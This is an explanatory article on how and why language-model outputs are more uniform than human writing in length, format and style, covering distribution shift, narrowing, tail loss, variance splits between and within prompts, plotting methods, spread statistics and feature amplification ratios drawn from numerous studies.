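# Why generative models write more uniformly than people: comparing lengths and formats with human reference texts, and explaining the gap

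## What does it mean for a model's writing to be more uniform than human writing?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use chatbots built on these models to produce emails, essays, survey answers, homework feedback and other texts that people also write unaided. Studies often find that a model's texts of one kind resemble each other more than human texts of that kind do. The similarity may be in length, layout, wording or ideas. Some studies don't find this pattern, and a few find the opposite.

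Suppose 1,000 people each answer a different request, such as for a recipe, help with a tax question, or a condolence note, and a model then answers the same 1,000 requests. The human answers range from "no idea, sorry" to a six-page essay, while the model's range from about 120 to about 600 words. Most of the human answers are plain paragraphs, but some are numbered lists, one is a table, and a fair number have no capital letters. Most of the model's answers have an opening sentence, a bulleted list under bold headings, and a closing line. Each of the model's answers might be good on its own, and the difference is visible only when the two sets are compared.

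This case is invented, but a real comparison has the same parts. The human pile is the reference set, the texts a researcher compares the model's answers with. The distribution of length in a pile is how often each length occurs, which a researcher can find by counting the answers under 50 words, those between 50 and 100, and so on. Layout has a distribution too, such as the share of answers with no list, one list or several.

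### Shift, narrowing and tail loss

A model's outputs can differ from a human reference set in their mean, their spread, or their extremes. A shift is a difference in the mean. Narrowing means the outputs vary less than the reference set. Tail loss means the outputs lack the reference set's rare values, such as very short or very long texts. Five invented answers per set are enough to show the difference between these. The standard deviation, in the last column, measures how far answers typically lie from the mean.

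| Set | Lengths in words | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference set | 20, 60, 150, 270, 500 | 200 | 173 |
| Shift, same spread | 120, 160, 250, 370, 600 | 300 | 173 |
| Narrowing, same mean | 180, 190, 200, 210, 220 | 200 | 14 |
| Tail loss, similar spread | 40, 40, 120, 380, 420 | 200 | 166 |

Comparing averages would not reveal the problem with the narrowed set, which has no answer under 180 words or over 220. The bottom row has lost both the 20-word and the 500-word answer, but its standard deviation has barely changed because the remaining answers are far from the middle. The shifted row shows that the categories overlap, because adding 100 words to every answer also removes the very short ones.

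Published comparisons often report only the shift in the average. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), real students' written reflections averaged 440 characters, and the versions that models wrote for the same exercise averaged between 1,578 and 2,329. These averages don't show whether the model versions also varied less. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) explains why that matters. Human texts are heterogeneous, so a model whose output is markedly more homogeneous has failed to simulate human language, even if its average style is right.

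Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, looked for all three differences. They had models write texts from the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of a news story, or only the title of a thread from "Explain Like I'm 5" (ELI5), a forum for simple explanations. They then compared these with the human originals on sentence length, reading difficulty and several measures of grammatical complexity. On most measures, the average shifted, the spread narrowed and the long tail shrank. Parse depth, the number of layers of phrases nested inside a sentence, was an exception. Its spread narrowed in the models' news and Wikipedia texts, but the slight tail of very deep sentences mostly remained. In their ELI5 texts, the spread did not clearly narrow.

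Whether models wrote more or less than people also depended on the kind of text. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 941 words for news stories, compared with 535 for the human ones, but 311 words for ELI5 texts, compared with 1,047 for the human ones.

A model's outputs can also vary more than the reference set, which is called over-dispersion. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) had four small models write 32 programs for each of about 2,600 coding problems and compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. The two Qwen models' programs varied more than the human solutions, and the two Gemma models' programs varied less.

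### One prompt or many

The 1,000 answers in the opening case reply to 1,000 different requests. Their spread therefore mixes two things: how much answers to one prompt differ among themselves, and how much the typical answer changes from prompt to prompt. For length the two add up exactly, provided each prompt has the same number of answers:

total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompt averages

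Suppose a simple question gets human answers of 50 and 150 words, and a harder one gets human answers of 250 and 350. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 2,500 within each prompt and 10,000 between the two prompts' averages, for a total of 12,500. If a model answers the simple question with 100 words both times and the harder one with 300 both times, its variance within prompts is zero, but the overall standard deviation falls only from 112 words to 100. A researcher who pooled all the answers could easily miss that the model's answers to the same prompt don't vary in length.

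To measure how much answers to one prompt vary, a researcher has to collect several of them. *CASTILLO* (2025) did this for length and found that, under fixed settings, the standard deviation of a model's answer lengths for one prompt can reach half their average. Finding out whether people vary more would require several human answers to the same prompts. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries and compared their meaning. After the models' first round of training as assistants, answers to the same query already read like paraphrases of each other.

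A model's writing can also be uniform across different prompts. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) had models introduce themselves as many different people, then compared the opening sentences of 500 texts per model after blanking out names and numbers. In the most extreme case, a fifth of the introductions by CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, opened with the same sentence template.

### Form and content

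A text's form includes its length, layout and sentence shape, while its content is its ideas and topics. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, describe content as "What to say?" and form as "How to say it?". They note that it is easy to word the same message in many ways, but almost impossible to vary the message without changing the wording. Varied form is therefore weak evidence that a set of answers varies in content.

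In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared maths problems and essay feedback from six models with the work of human curriculum writers and teachers, and found the models' work more uniform. To see how much of the variety was superficial, they replaced details such as quotations from student essays and suggested rewordings with neutral labels. The models' feedback comments were 27–50% more similar to each other in meaning than the teachers' were before this masking, and 48–59% more similar after it. Prompts that asked for more diverse output raised the diversity scores, but largely through new wordings of the same few kinds of task. The models also showed tail loss, using the kinds of task most common among human teachers even more often and the rare ones even less.

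*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a survey experiment on crowdworkers, compared answers from participants suspected of using a chatbot with all the others, on a question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The suspected answers were longer (a median of 31 words against 12) and each touched on more themes (four against one), but they were more like one another, both in the words they shared and in overall meaning. The researchers only inferred chatbot use, from copying, pasting and self-reports. Some of the overlap may also come from length, because longer answers on one topic have more chances to repeat each other.

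### How a model comes to write as it does

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

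p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Token sampling also determines a text's length and layout. The text ends when the model samples an end marker, and the symbols that open headings and bullet points are tokens too. Modest preferences compound over many choices. If a text involves ten independent choices and the model gives the favourite option a 60% chance each time, about 0.6% of its texts will have the favourite in all ten places. If the chance is 90%, about 35% will.

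The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large and mixed collection of it. Asked a question, it may answer, or it may continue with three more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns it into an assistant, commonly in these stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers collect prompts with example answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. As *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes of reasoning tasks, this can teach the format and conventions of an answer as well as its substance.
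- **Preference training.** The model learns from comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL).** The model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

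Not every model goes through all of these training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the open Olmo 3 family, in which two lines of models go through SFT, DPO and RL in that order and another goes straight from the base model to RL. With families like this, researchers can measure variety after each stage. Form and content can change at different stages. In the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print, the ideas have already converged after SFT, while bold type becomes more common after RL.

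In the extreme case, usually called mode collapse, a model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of output although many others would be acceptable. According to *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), developers introduced instruction tuning, a form of SFT, in 2022, and researchers soon began to assess how stereotyped model text was. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that checks that grade answers one at a time can miss collapse during reinforcement learning, because the reward rises and each output scores well on its own.

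Skobelev and colleagues, however, use the term "mode collapse" whenever a model's answers coincide more often than those of the population it is meant to imitate, which is closer to narrowing. The two ideas differ when people also give similar answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 69% of the participants not suspected of using a chatbot described the shape of a red ball as "round" or "circle", so always answering "round" would hardly be a flaw in a model. The same survey asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, a question with many acceptable answers. Of the 46 answers suspected of coming from a chatbot, 16 named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with only one of all the other answers.

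### Two meanings of "demonstration bias"

One proposed cause of uniform writing is that models copy the examples they are given. The term "demonstration" can be confusing here because it can mean either an example in the prompt or an example answer in the fine-tuning data.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*, use "demonstration bias" to describe a problem with examples in the prompt, which is that a few examples fit many possible rules and the model may pick up the wrong one. They showed GPT-3.5 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to state the task, and one of its faulty instructions was about reviews of comedy. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead warns about training data, where pure imitation can reproduce the "demonstrator stylistic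 bias", the habits of whoever wrote the example answers.

An in-context example, meaning one placed in the prompt, affects the model's answers only while it is in the prompt. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the model itself, so it can affect answers to every later prompt. The two therefore need separate tests, and Schoch and Ji (2025) ran both in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*. They chose examples so that one category contained only short texts and the other only long ones, then put 16 examples in the prompt in one experiment and fine-tuned the model on 200 in the other. In both experiments, models did worse on texts whose length did not match the examples for their category. In-context examples with the opposite pattern could also counteract a length bias from fine-tuning. These were classification tasks, so they show that models pick up on length in their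 examples, but not that they go on to write at that length.

### Where uniformity does harm

Uniform writing may not be a problem for someone who wants one good answer, but it matters more when many outputs must represent a population. Developers use model-written text as synthetic training data, and Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained repeatedly on model output lost the tails of the original distribution. A spam filter trained on synthetic emails of 100 to 200 words would learn little about two-word messages.

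A similar problem arises when models simulate users answering surveys. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that the model's responses covered a narrower range than human responses and used fewer of the available options. On 28 outcomes in one dataset, the model gave the same response for every simulated participant. A researcher who relied on those responses would underestimate how much people disagree.

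Some readers also feel that all the answers sound alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of work on output diversity, says that readers value the unpredictable shifts of tone and rhythm in human writing. It also reports that each new essay adds less variety to a collection when a model writes the essays than when people do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a single essay will not notice this, but a teacher marking a whole class's essays might.

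## How are the lengths of model and human texts compared?

Researchers can compare the lengths of human and model texts in words, characters or tokens, as long as they count both sets in the same way. The units don't convert at a fixed rate. *CASTILLO* equates 15,000 tokens with about 11,000 words, but a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits rare and misspelled words into more pieces than common ones. A human set full of typos and unusual names can therefore contain more tokens than a model's set with the same number of words.

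Tokenisers also differ between model families. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 12 models with reference answers, most of them human, on five sets of questions. For each open model, the paper used the model's own tokeniser to measure both its answers and the reference answers. That keeps each model's ratio to the reference answers fair, but 100 tokens from one model may not be as much text as 100 tokens from another.

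Researchers also have to decide whether to count a model's reasoning as part of its answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and the steps can be longer than the reply. In the same study, one small DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 586 tokens on Dolly, a set of instructions with human-written replies. That is more than eight times the human average of 68, but about 65% of the model's tokens were reasoning. Without the reasoning, its replies averaged about 206 tokens, three times the human average.

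### Plotting the lengths

A histogram groups text lengths into bins, such as 0–49 and 50–99 words, and shows the share of texts in each as a bar. Its shape depends on the bin width. If the bins are 200 words wide, a model that always writes 100 words looks the same as one whose texts range from 10 to 190, while two-word bins make random gaps in a small sample look like real structure.

A smoothed density plot, or kernel density estimate, replaces each text with a small hump centred on its length and adds up the humps:

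density(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here *n* is the number of texts, *xᵢ* is the length of each one, *K* is the shape of the hump and *h* is its width. Several of these curves fit on one chart, which makes it easy to compare many models. However, smoothing widens every distribution, and narrow ones proportionally more. With bell-shaped humps, the variance of the curve is the variance of the data plus h². For example, if two sets have standard deviations of 52 and 21 words, a ratio of 0.40, smoothing with *h* at 30 words gives curves with standard deviations of 60 and 37, a ratio of 0.61. The chart therefore understates how much narrower the second set is. Smoothing also blurs any pile-up of texts at one exact length.

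Some charts instead show a normal curve fitted from only the mean and standard deviation. Such a curve fits lengths badly because they can't fall below zero but can run very high. The five human answers in the earlier table had a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 173. A normal curve with those values would give about 12% of texts a negative length. It would also look just as smooth if the longest texts were missing.

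*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and fitted several standard distributions to the lengths for each prompt. If a model had the same chance of stopping at every token, the lengths would follow an exponential distribution, but that fitted only 10.7% of the prompts. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of length is normally distributed, fitted 60.3%, and the log-t, a variant with heavier tails, fitted 93.1%. The paper attributes this to differences in how likely answers are to end. For example, a model that has opened a bracket in a data file will rarely stop before closing it.

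These long tails are a good reason to plot lengths on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 50 to 100 words is as wide as the step from 500 to 1,000. In the same data, the 90th percentile for a prompt (the length that 90% of answers don't exceed) averaged 4.6 times the median, and the 99th percentile averaged 10.8 times. An ordinary axis that fits the rare long answers would squeeze most of the others into a small part of the chart. On a log axis, multiplying every length by the same factor, such as two, also shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. The drawback is that large differences in word count look small at the long end.

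A cumulative curve needs no bins or smoothing. Its height at length *x*, written F(x), is the share of texts with *x* words or fewer. The curve is steeper when the texts vary less in length, and a token limit that cuts off many answers appears as a vertical jump. A lack of very short or very long texts is hard to see because the curve is close to 0 or 1 at those lengths.

Extremes are easier to see in a quantile-quantile plot, which shows each percentile of the human lengths on the horizontal axis against the same percentile of the model lengths on the vertical axis. If the two distributions match, the points lie on the diagonal. Adding 100 words to every model text moves the points up by 100, and narrowing the spread of model lengths makes their slope flatter than the diagonal. With tail loss, the points follow the diagonal through the middle and level off at one or both ends. The pattern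 that Ju and colleagues found on most of their measures (a shifted mean, less spread and a shorter tail) would produce all three effects. The points at the ends depend on very few texts, though, so they are erratic in small samples.

A quantile-quantile plot doesn't show which texts answer the same prompt. A scatter plot with one point per prompt does, so it can show whether a model's long answers go with the prompts that get long human answers. Poddar and colleagues drew one for Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, and most of the points lay above the diagonal, where the model's answer is longer than the reference answer to the same question.

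### From plots to numbers

With M for the model's lengths and H for the human ones, the usual statistics are:

- **Ratio of means:** mean(M) / mean(H)
- **Standard deviation (SD) ratio:** SD(M) / SD(H)
- **Coefficient-of-variation (CV) ratio:** [SD(M) / mean(M)] / [SD(H) / mean(H)]
- **Percentile ratio:** [P90(M) / P10(M)] / [P90(H) / P10(H)], where P90 and P10 are the 90th and 10th percentiles
- **Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:** the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, max |F_M(x) − F_H(x)|
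- **Wasserstein distance:** the area between the two cumulative curves, ∫ |F_M(x) − F_H(x)| dx

The SD, CV and percentile ratios all compare spread, so a value below 1 means that lengths vary less than in the human set. The results below compare each invented set of five answers from the earlier table with the human set.

| Set | Ratio of means | SD ratio | CV ratio | Percentile ratio | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein |
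|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, same spread | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 100 words |
| Narrowing, same mean | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 136 words |
| Tail loss, similar spread | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 52 words |

The ratio of means misses narrowing, and it is also sensitive to how short the human texts are. In the study by Poddar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 123 tokens on Dolly, compared with 68 for the reference answers, and 23 on questions about tweets, compared with 4. The ratio is only 1.8 on Dolly and 5.7 on the tweet questions, even though the difference in tokens is about three times as large on Dolly. The study's 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, so their ratios (1 to 3 for GPT-3.5, and often over 10 for the Phi-3 models) may not hold for current models. The study also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so a model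 would normally give the same answer to a question every time.

Whether to use the SD ratio or the CV ratio depends on what counts as a real difference in spread. Both come from statistics for comparing groups in medicine and ecology, where researchers usually take their logarithms. According to *One dataset, four meta-analyses*, the log SD ratio shows whether the standard deviation changes, while the log CV ratio shows whether it changes more or less than the mean. *Understanding variability* explains that standard deviations often grow with the mean, so a group can look more variable only because its values are larger. If a model made every text three times as long, its SD ratio would be 3 and its CV ratio would be 1.

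The CV ratio can also mislead. The shifted set in the table represents a model that has the human range of lengths but adds a 100-word introduction to every text. Its CV ratio of 0.67 looks like narrowing, although the lengths differ by as many words as before. The percentile ratio falls even further, to 0.33, because 100 extra words lengthen the shortest texts by the largest proportion. However, a single very long text barely affects the percentile ratio. If the mean and standard deviation of both sets are reported, readers can calculate the SD and CV ratios.

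The two distances measure any difference between the distributions, so the table has large values for both the shift and the narrowing. Subtracting each set's own mean from its lengths first can distinguish them. The shifted set's Wasserstein distance then drops from 100 words to 0, while the narrowed set's stays at 136. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares many linguistic features of model and human text, reports differences in means because they are easy to interpret, and Wasserstein distances because they capture the rest of the distribution.

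The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance also serves as a significance test. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a study of whether models can generate random numbers from a given distribution, uses it as a pass-or-fail check and uses the Wasserstein distance to measure the size of the error. A pass on a small sample is weak evidence that two distributions match, because the smallest gap the test detects at the usual 5% level is about 0.16 with 150 texts on each side, compared with 0.02 with 10,000.

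Every ratio also needs a margin of error, and a bootstrap interval is a simple way to get one. The researcher draws a new sample from each set, as large as the set itself and with repeats allowed, and recomputes the ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the researcher reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the model and human texts answer the same prompts, the researcher should draw whole prompts with all their texts, because texts on one prompt aren't independent.

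When a paper gives only means and standard deviations, a formula can stand in for the bootstrap. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* writes out the log SD ratio with a correction for small samples. In the notation used here, it is:

ln SD ratio = ln(SD(M) / SD(H)) + 1 / (2(n_M − 1)) − 1 / (2(n_H − 1))

For independent and roughly normal data, the sampling variance of this number is about 1 / (2(n_M − 1)) + 1 / (2(n_H − 1)).

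### A worked example with research abstracts

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, studied how readers judge research summaries, and their appendix gives enough detail to calculate the length ratios. They took 150 machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so that the original abstracts were very probably written by people. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then wrote two more abstracts for each paper, a "generated" version from the full paper without its abstract and a "rewritten" version from the original abstract.

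| Abstracts | Mean tokens | SD | CV | Ratio of means | SD ratio | CV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 189.2 | 52.5 | 0.28 | | | |
| Generated | 175.0 | 46.8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Rewritten | 142.8 | 21.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Generation barely reduced the spread of lengths. The standard deviation fell slightly, mostly in proportion to the mean, so the CV ratio stayed close to 1. Rewriting reduced the spread strongly. The rewritten abstracts were about a quarter shorter on average, but their standard deviation fell by 59%, much more than the shortening alone would explain.

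The formula above gives the generated abstracts' SD ratio a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 1.05, which includes 1. The interval for the rewritten abstracts is about 0.35 to 0.48. Both intervals are rough, because the three versions of an abstract aren't independent and the generated lengths aren't normally distributed. Akpinar and colleagues' significance tests for length show that the human abstracts were longer on average, but they don't compare the spread of lengths.

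From their density plot, Akpinar and colleagues describe both kinds of model abstract as more consistent in length than the human ones, apart from a few generated abstracts of more than 350 tokens. Those few can keep the standard deviation high even if the rest are similar in length. If, hypothetically, three of the 150 abstracts had 400 tokens each, the other 147 would have a standard deviation of about 34, and their SD ratio would be 0.65 instead of 0.89. Most generated abstracts may therefore be more uniform in length than the ratio suggests, and a percentile ratio would help to settle this.

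Both prompts included a guideline that an abstract should have 150 to 200 words. The people who wrote the original abstracts had not all followed that guideline, so it may explain some of the narrowing. It can't explain all of it, because the generated abstracts had the same guideline and kept most of the human spread. The rewritten abstracts also didn't follow it well. They averaged 143 tokens, and a text normally has fewer words than tokens, so their average length was probably below the 150-word minimum.

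The groups of abstracts with more uniform lengths did not have more uniform wording. Akpinar and colleagues measured how similar the vocabulary was within each group, using a score that gives more weight to words found in few abstracts. The human abstracts were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.101, compared with 0.098 for the generated abstracts and 0.081 for the rewritten ones. The differences are small, and shorter texts have fewer chances to share words. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that researchers follow strong conventions when they write abstracts.

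### Variation between prompts and within them

That study has only one abstract of each kind per paper, so its total variance can't be split into between-prompt and within-prompt parts using the earlier formula. This invented example shows why the split matters. Its figures are standard deviations of length, in words.

| Writer | Between prompts | Within prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 80 | 100 |
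| Model A | 60 | 25 | 65 |
| Model B | 25 | 60 | 65 |

Both models have a total SD ratio of 0.65, and their histograms could look identical. Model A adjusts its length to the request as much as people do (a ratio of 1 between prompts), but its answers to the same request are all nearly the same length (0.31 within prompts). Model B comes closer to human variation when a request is repeated (0.75 within prompts), but it gives simple and hard questions answers of similar average length (0.42 between prompts).

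One human text per prompt isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The single texts have a total standard deviation of 100, which is consistent with the 60 and 80 in the table, but also with 80 and 60, or 99 and 14. Collecting many model answers per prompt doesn't help, because the human value in each ratio is still unknown. A correlation across prompts between the human length and the model's average length would show that both vary with the request, but not how much people differ when they answer the same one.

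Two human texts per prompt are enough to estimate the split if the researcher corrects for chance variation in each prompt's average. This variation inflates the apparent variance between prompts by the within-prompt variance divided by the number of texts per prompt, so the researcher has to subtract that amount. Without the correction, the people in the example would seem to have a standard deviation of about 82 between prompts instead of 60, with two texts each. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies a split of this kind to models' scores on reworded test questions and shows that it is equivalent to a standard method, random-effects analysis of variance.

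*What Comes Next?* (2023) uses several human texts per prompt for this reason. For each prompt, it compares the average distance between two model outputs with the average distance between two human texts, so the target is the variation among the human texts rather than any one of them. Collision ratios, which compare how often two answers to the same prompt match, also require several human answers per prompt.

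*CogGym* (2026) compared the variability of recent models with that of people, but for judgements on a numerical scale rather than text lengths. Over repeated runs on the same item, the models showed only part of the variability found among human participants: 72% for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. Even models that tracked the average human judgement fairly well varied too little on the same item.

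The large collections of repeated answers used to study length cover only models, because they were built to help servers plan their work. *CASTILLO* has ten answers per prompt from 13 open models, released between 2023 and early 2025, on seven sets of prompts. The average coefficient of variation in length within a prompt ran from 7% to 45%, depending on the model and the prompts, and was often highest for programming tasks. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* found a much higher average, 109%. Different prompts and settings may explain part of the difference, and so may sample size. If one answer in a hundred is unusually long, ten draws miss it about 90% of the time, while 100 draws usually catch it.

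Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Length Prediction* how much the lengths of model answers vary within and between prompts. They generated 16 answers per prompt in mathematics, programming, long-text and chat tasks, and measured distances from medians because a few very long answers can shift a mean substantially. Answers from Qwen-2.5-7B were typically about 43 tokens from the median for their own prompt, while the prompts' medians were about 132 tokens from a single length guessed for every prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 37 and 95 tokens. Both models' answer lengths therefore varied more between prompts than within them. Without human answers to the same prompts, these figures can't show which kind of variation is smaller than it should be.

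The amount of output also depends on the model. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of model explained 51% of the variance in output quantity, repeated runs of the same model explained 34%, and prompt wording explained only 4%. Pooling several models can therefore produce a wide distribution even if each model's own range is narrow. According to the study, researchers who take only one sample per prompt can also mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt or the model.

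### Limits, instructions and filters

Measured lengths also depend on the token limit that nearly every experiment sets. Answers that would run longer are cut off and recorded at the limit, which statisticians call censoring. Censoring lowers the mean and usually the standard deviation, but the median stays correct as long as fewer than half of the answers reach the limit.

Poddar and colleagues cut answers off at about 2,000 tokens. Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens on the questions about tweets, so well over half of its answers must have exceeded 1,000 tokens, and many probably hit the limit. That average depends heavily on the limit. Akpinar and colleagues say they set their limit of 1,838 tokens at the human mean plus two standard deviations, but by their own figures that would be 294. The larger number may be a count of characters. Either way, the limit can't explain their result, because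 they report that the model's abstracts stayed well below it.

Length instructions affect the comparison more directly. *RECOM* (2026) asked five models to answer questions from Reddit in "under 50 words", and their average lengths ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words, while the human replies averaged 19. A model that follows such an instruction can't give long answers, so their absence doesn't show how it would write without the limit. The models still differed from one another, with the highest average 2.8 times the lowest.

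The people who write reference texts can also be given instructions. *What Comes Next?* notes that the people who wrote replies for one of its dialogue datasets had to avoid short generic ones such as "Sure" and write at least 8 to 10 words. A model that never wrote a one-word reply would match those replies well, even though one-word replies are common in real conversation.

Filtering out faulty answers can change a standard deviation more than any of the above. In one case from *CASTILLO*, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered a programming question ten times, with these lengths in tokens: 497, 531, 528, 13,443, 449, 353, 476, 420, 636 and 423. In the 13,443-token answer, the model got stuck repeating the word "Wally". With that answer included, the standard deviation is about 4,100 tokens and the coefficient of variation is 2.3. Without it, they fall to 82 tokens and 0.17, while the median falls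 only from 487 to 476 tokens.

*CASTILLO* flagged a set of ten answers if any reached the limit of 15,000 tokens, or if the standard deviation of their lengths was more than twice the mean and at least one answer had 8,500 tokens or more. This rule flagged 956 of roughly 130,000 sets, and over 40% of the flagged sets came from the smallest Llama model. Removing answers stuck in loops is reasonable when measuring how much a model's usable answers vary. But a rule based on length alone could also remove legitimate long texts, and applying it only to the model's texts would cut the tail of their length distribution but not of the human one.

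Research on detecting machine-written text often removes length differences so that detectors can't rely on them. For most of its datasets, *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) dropped human documents under 200 words, asked the models for 150 words, and then cut each human text and its model counterpart to the length of the shorter one. The two sets then have the same lengths, so every length ratio is 1 and every distance is 0, however long the original texts were.

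## How are format and style compared?

Format and style have many parts, so researchers usually start by counting features that a program can find, such as headings, lists, bold type or semicolons. They report either the share of texts that contain a feature or its rate per 1,000 words, and the two measures can give very different results. Suppose a model writes 100 texts with one heading each, and a person writes 100 texts of the same length, of which ten have ten headings each and the rest have none. Both average one heading per text, so their rates are equal, but 100% of the model's texts have a heading, compared with 10% of the person's.

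In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of count to compare models with one another. To check which features readers notice, they also had annotators rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in form. The ratings correlated most strongly with list use (0.59), followed by list density (0.55), length (0.41) and heading use (0.39). These are rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

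An average rate means little unless we also know how much human writers vary. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in eight published essays and found a mean of 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-5.4 used 1.43 per 1,000 words, which is below the human mean but well inside the human range.

### The amplification ratio

The amplification ratio compares how often a feature occurs in model and human text:

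amplification ratio = rate in model text / rate in human text

A ratio of 3 means that the model uses the feature three times as often as people do. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, calculated it for 24 features in 17 models: 13 existing ones and four small ones from the study's own training runs. Each model wrote 1,000 texts in reply to 15 prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. The human rates came from 100,000-document samples of two collections of training text, Dolma for the OLMo models and The Pile for the others. These are some of the results for the 13 existing models:

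| Feature | Average ratio | Human rate per million tokens, The Pile | Human rate per million tokens, Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 169 | 340 | 0.42 |
| "In conclusion" | 50 | 14 | 4.6 |
| "Delve into" | 37 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Bullet points | 31 | 1,120 | 89 |
| Numbered lists | 19 | 580 | 270 |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | 3.3 | 54 | 64 |
| Em dashes | 0.18 | 380 | 740 |
| Semicolons | 0.032 | 8,760 | 1,400 |

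The average ratio for headings comes almost entirely from one model. OLMo-Instruct, a small open model, had a ratio of 2,097, about 96% of the sum of all 13 models' ratios. The other 12 averaged about 7.8. OLMo-Instruct's ratio is so high because headings are very rare in the Dolma sample. At Dolma's rate of 0.42 per million tokens, a sample of 30 million tokens would contain about 13 headings. The model's own rate works out to about 880 per million tokens, which is only 2.6 times the rate in The Pile.

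As with mean lengths, a small human figure inflates the ratio. If a model uses one heading per 1,000 words, the ratio is 2 when people average 0.5, but 1,000 when they average 0.001. The human rate may also be low because Mahapatra's program looked for headings in Markdown, which marks them with "#" signs. Web pages code their headings differently, and conversion to plain text often drops the code, so the program probably missed many human headings.

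*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which post-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often. Ratios that large are possible only for features that are rare in human text, as these two words are. Papers should report rates as well as ratios, because a ratio alone doesn't show whether the model uses such a word in every text or in one text out of fifty.

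Averaging the ratios of different features causes another problem, because overuse of one feature can cancel underuse of another. Mahapatra trained four small models from scratch, three of them with an objective that rewarded less predictable output. The one with the strongest reward had an average ratio of 0.78, and Mahapatra judged it much closer to human style than the commercial models. However, it never used ten of the 24 features, and it used "robust" 4.6 times as often as people do. It was also far worse at predicting ordinary text than the model without the reward, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 787 compared with 48.

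A high amplification ratio is evidence of a shift, but the model's texts may still vary as much as human texts or more. Suppose 10% of human texts have headings, so that two random human texts differ on this feature 18% of the time. If 50% of a model's texts have headings, it uses them five times as often, but two of its texts differ 50% of the time. The variation falls below the human level only when nearly all of the model's texts have headings. At 98%, two texts differ about 4% of the time.

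Mahapatra also compared four base models with their post-trained versions. The average ratio across all features rose by 1,194% for OLMo-1B, 174% for Llama-3.2-3B and 138% for Mistral-7B, and fell by 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. None of these changes was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.25), and Mahapatra concludes that post-training is not the cause of the "AI voice".

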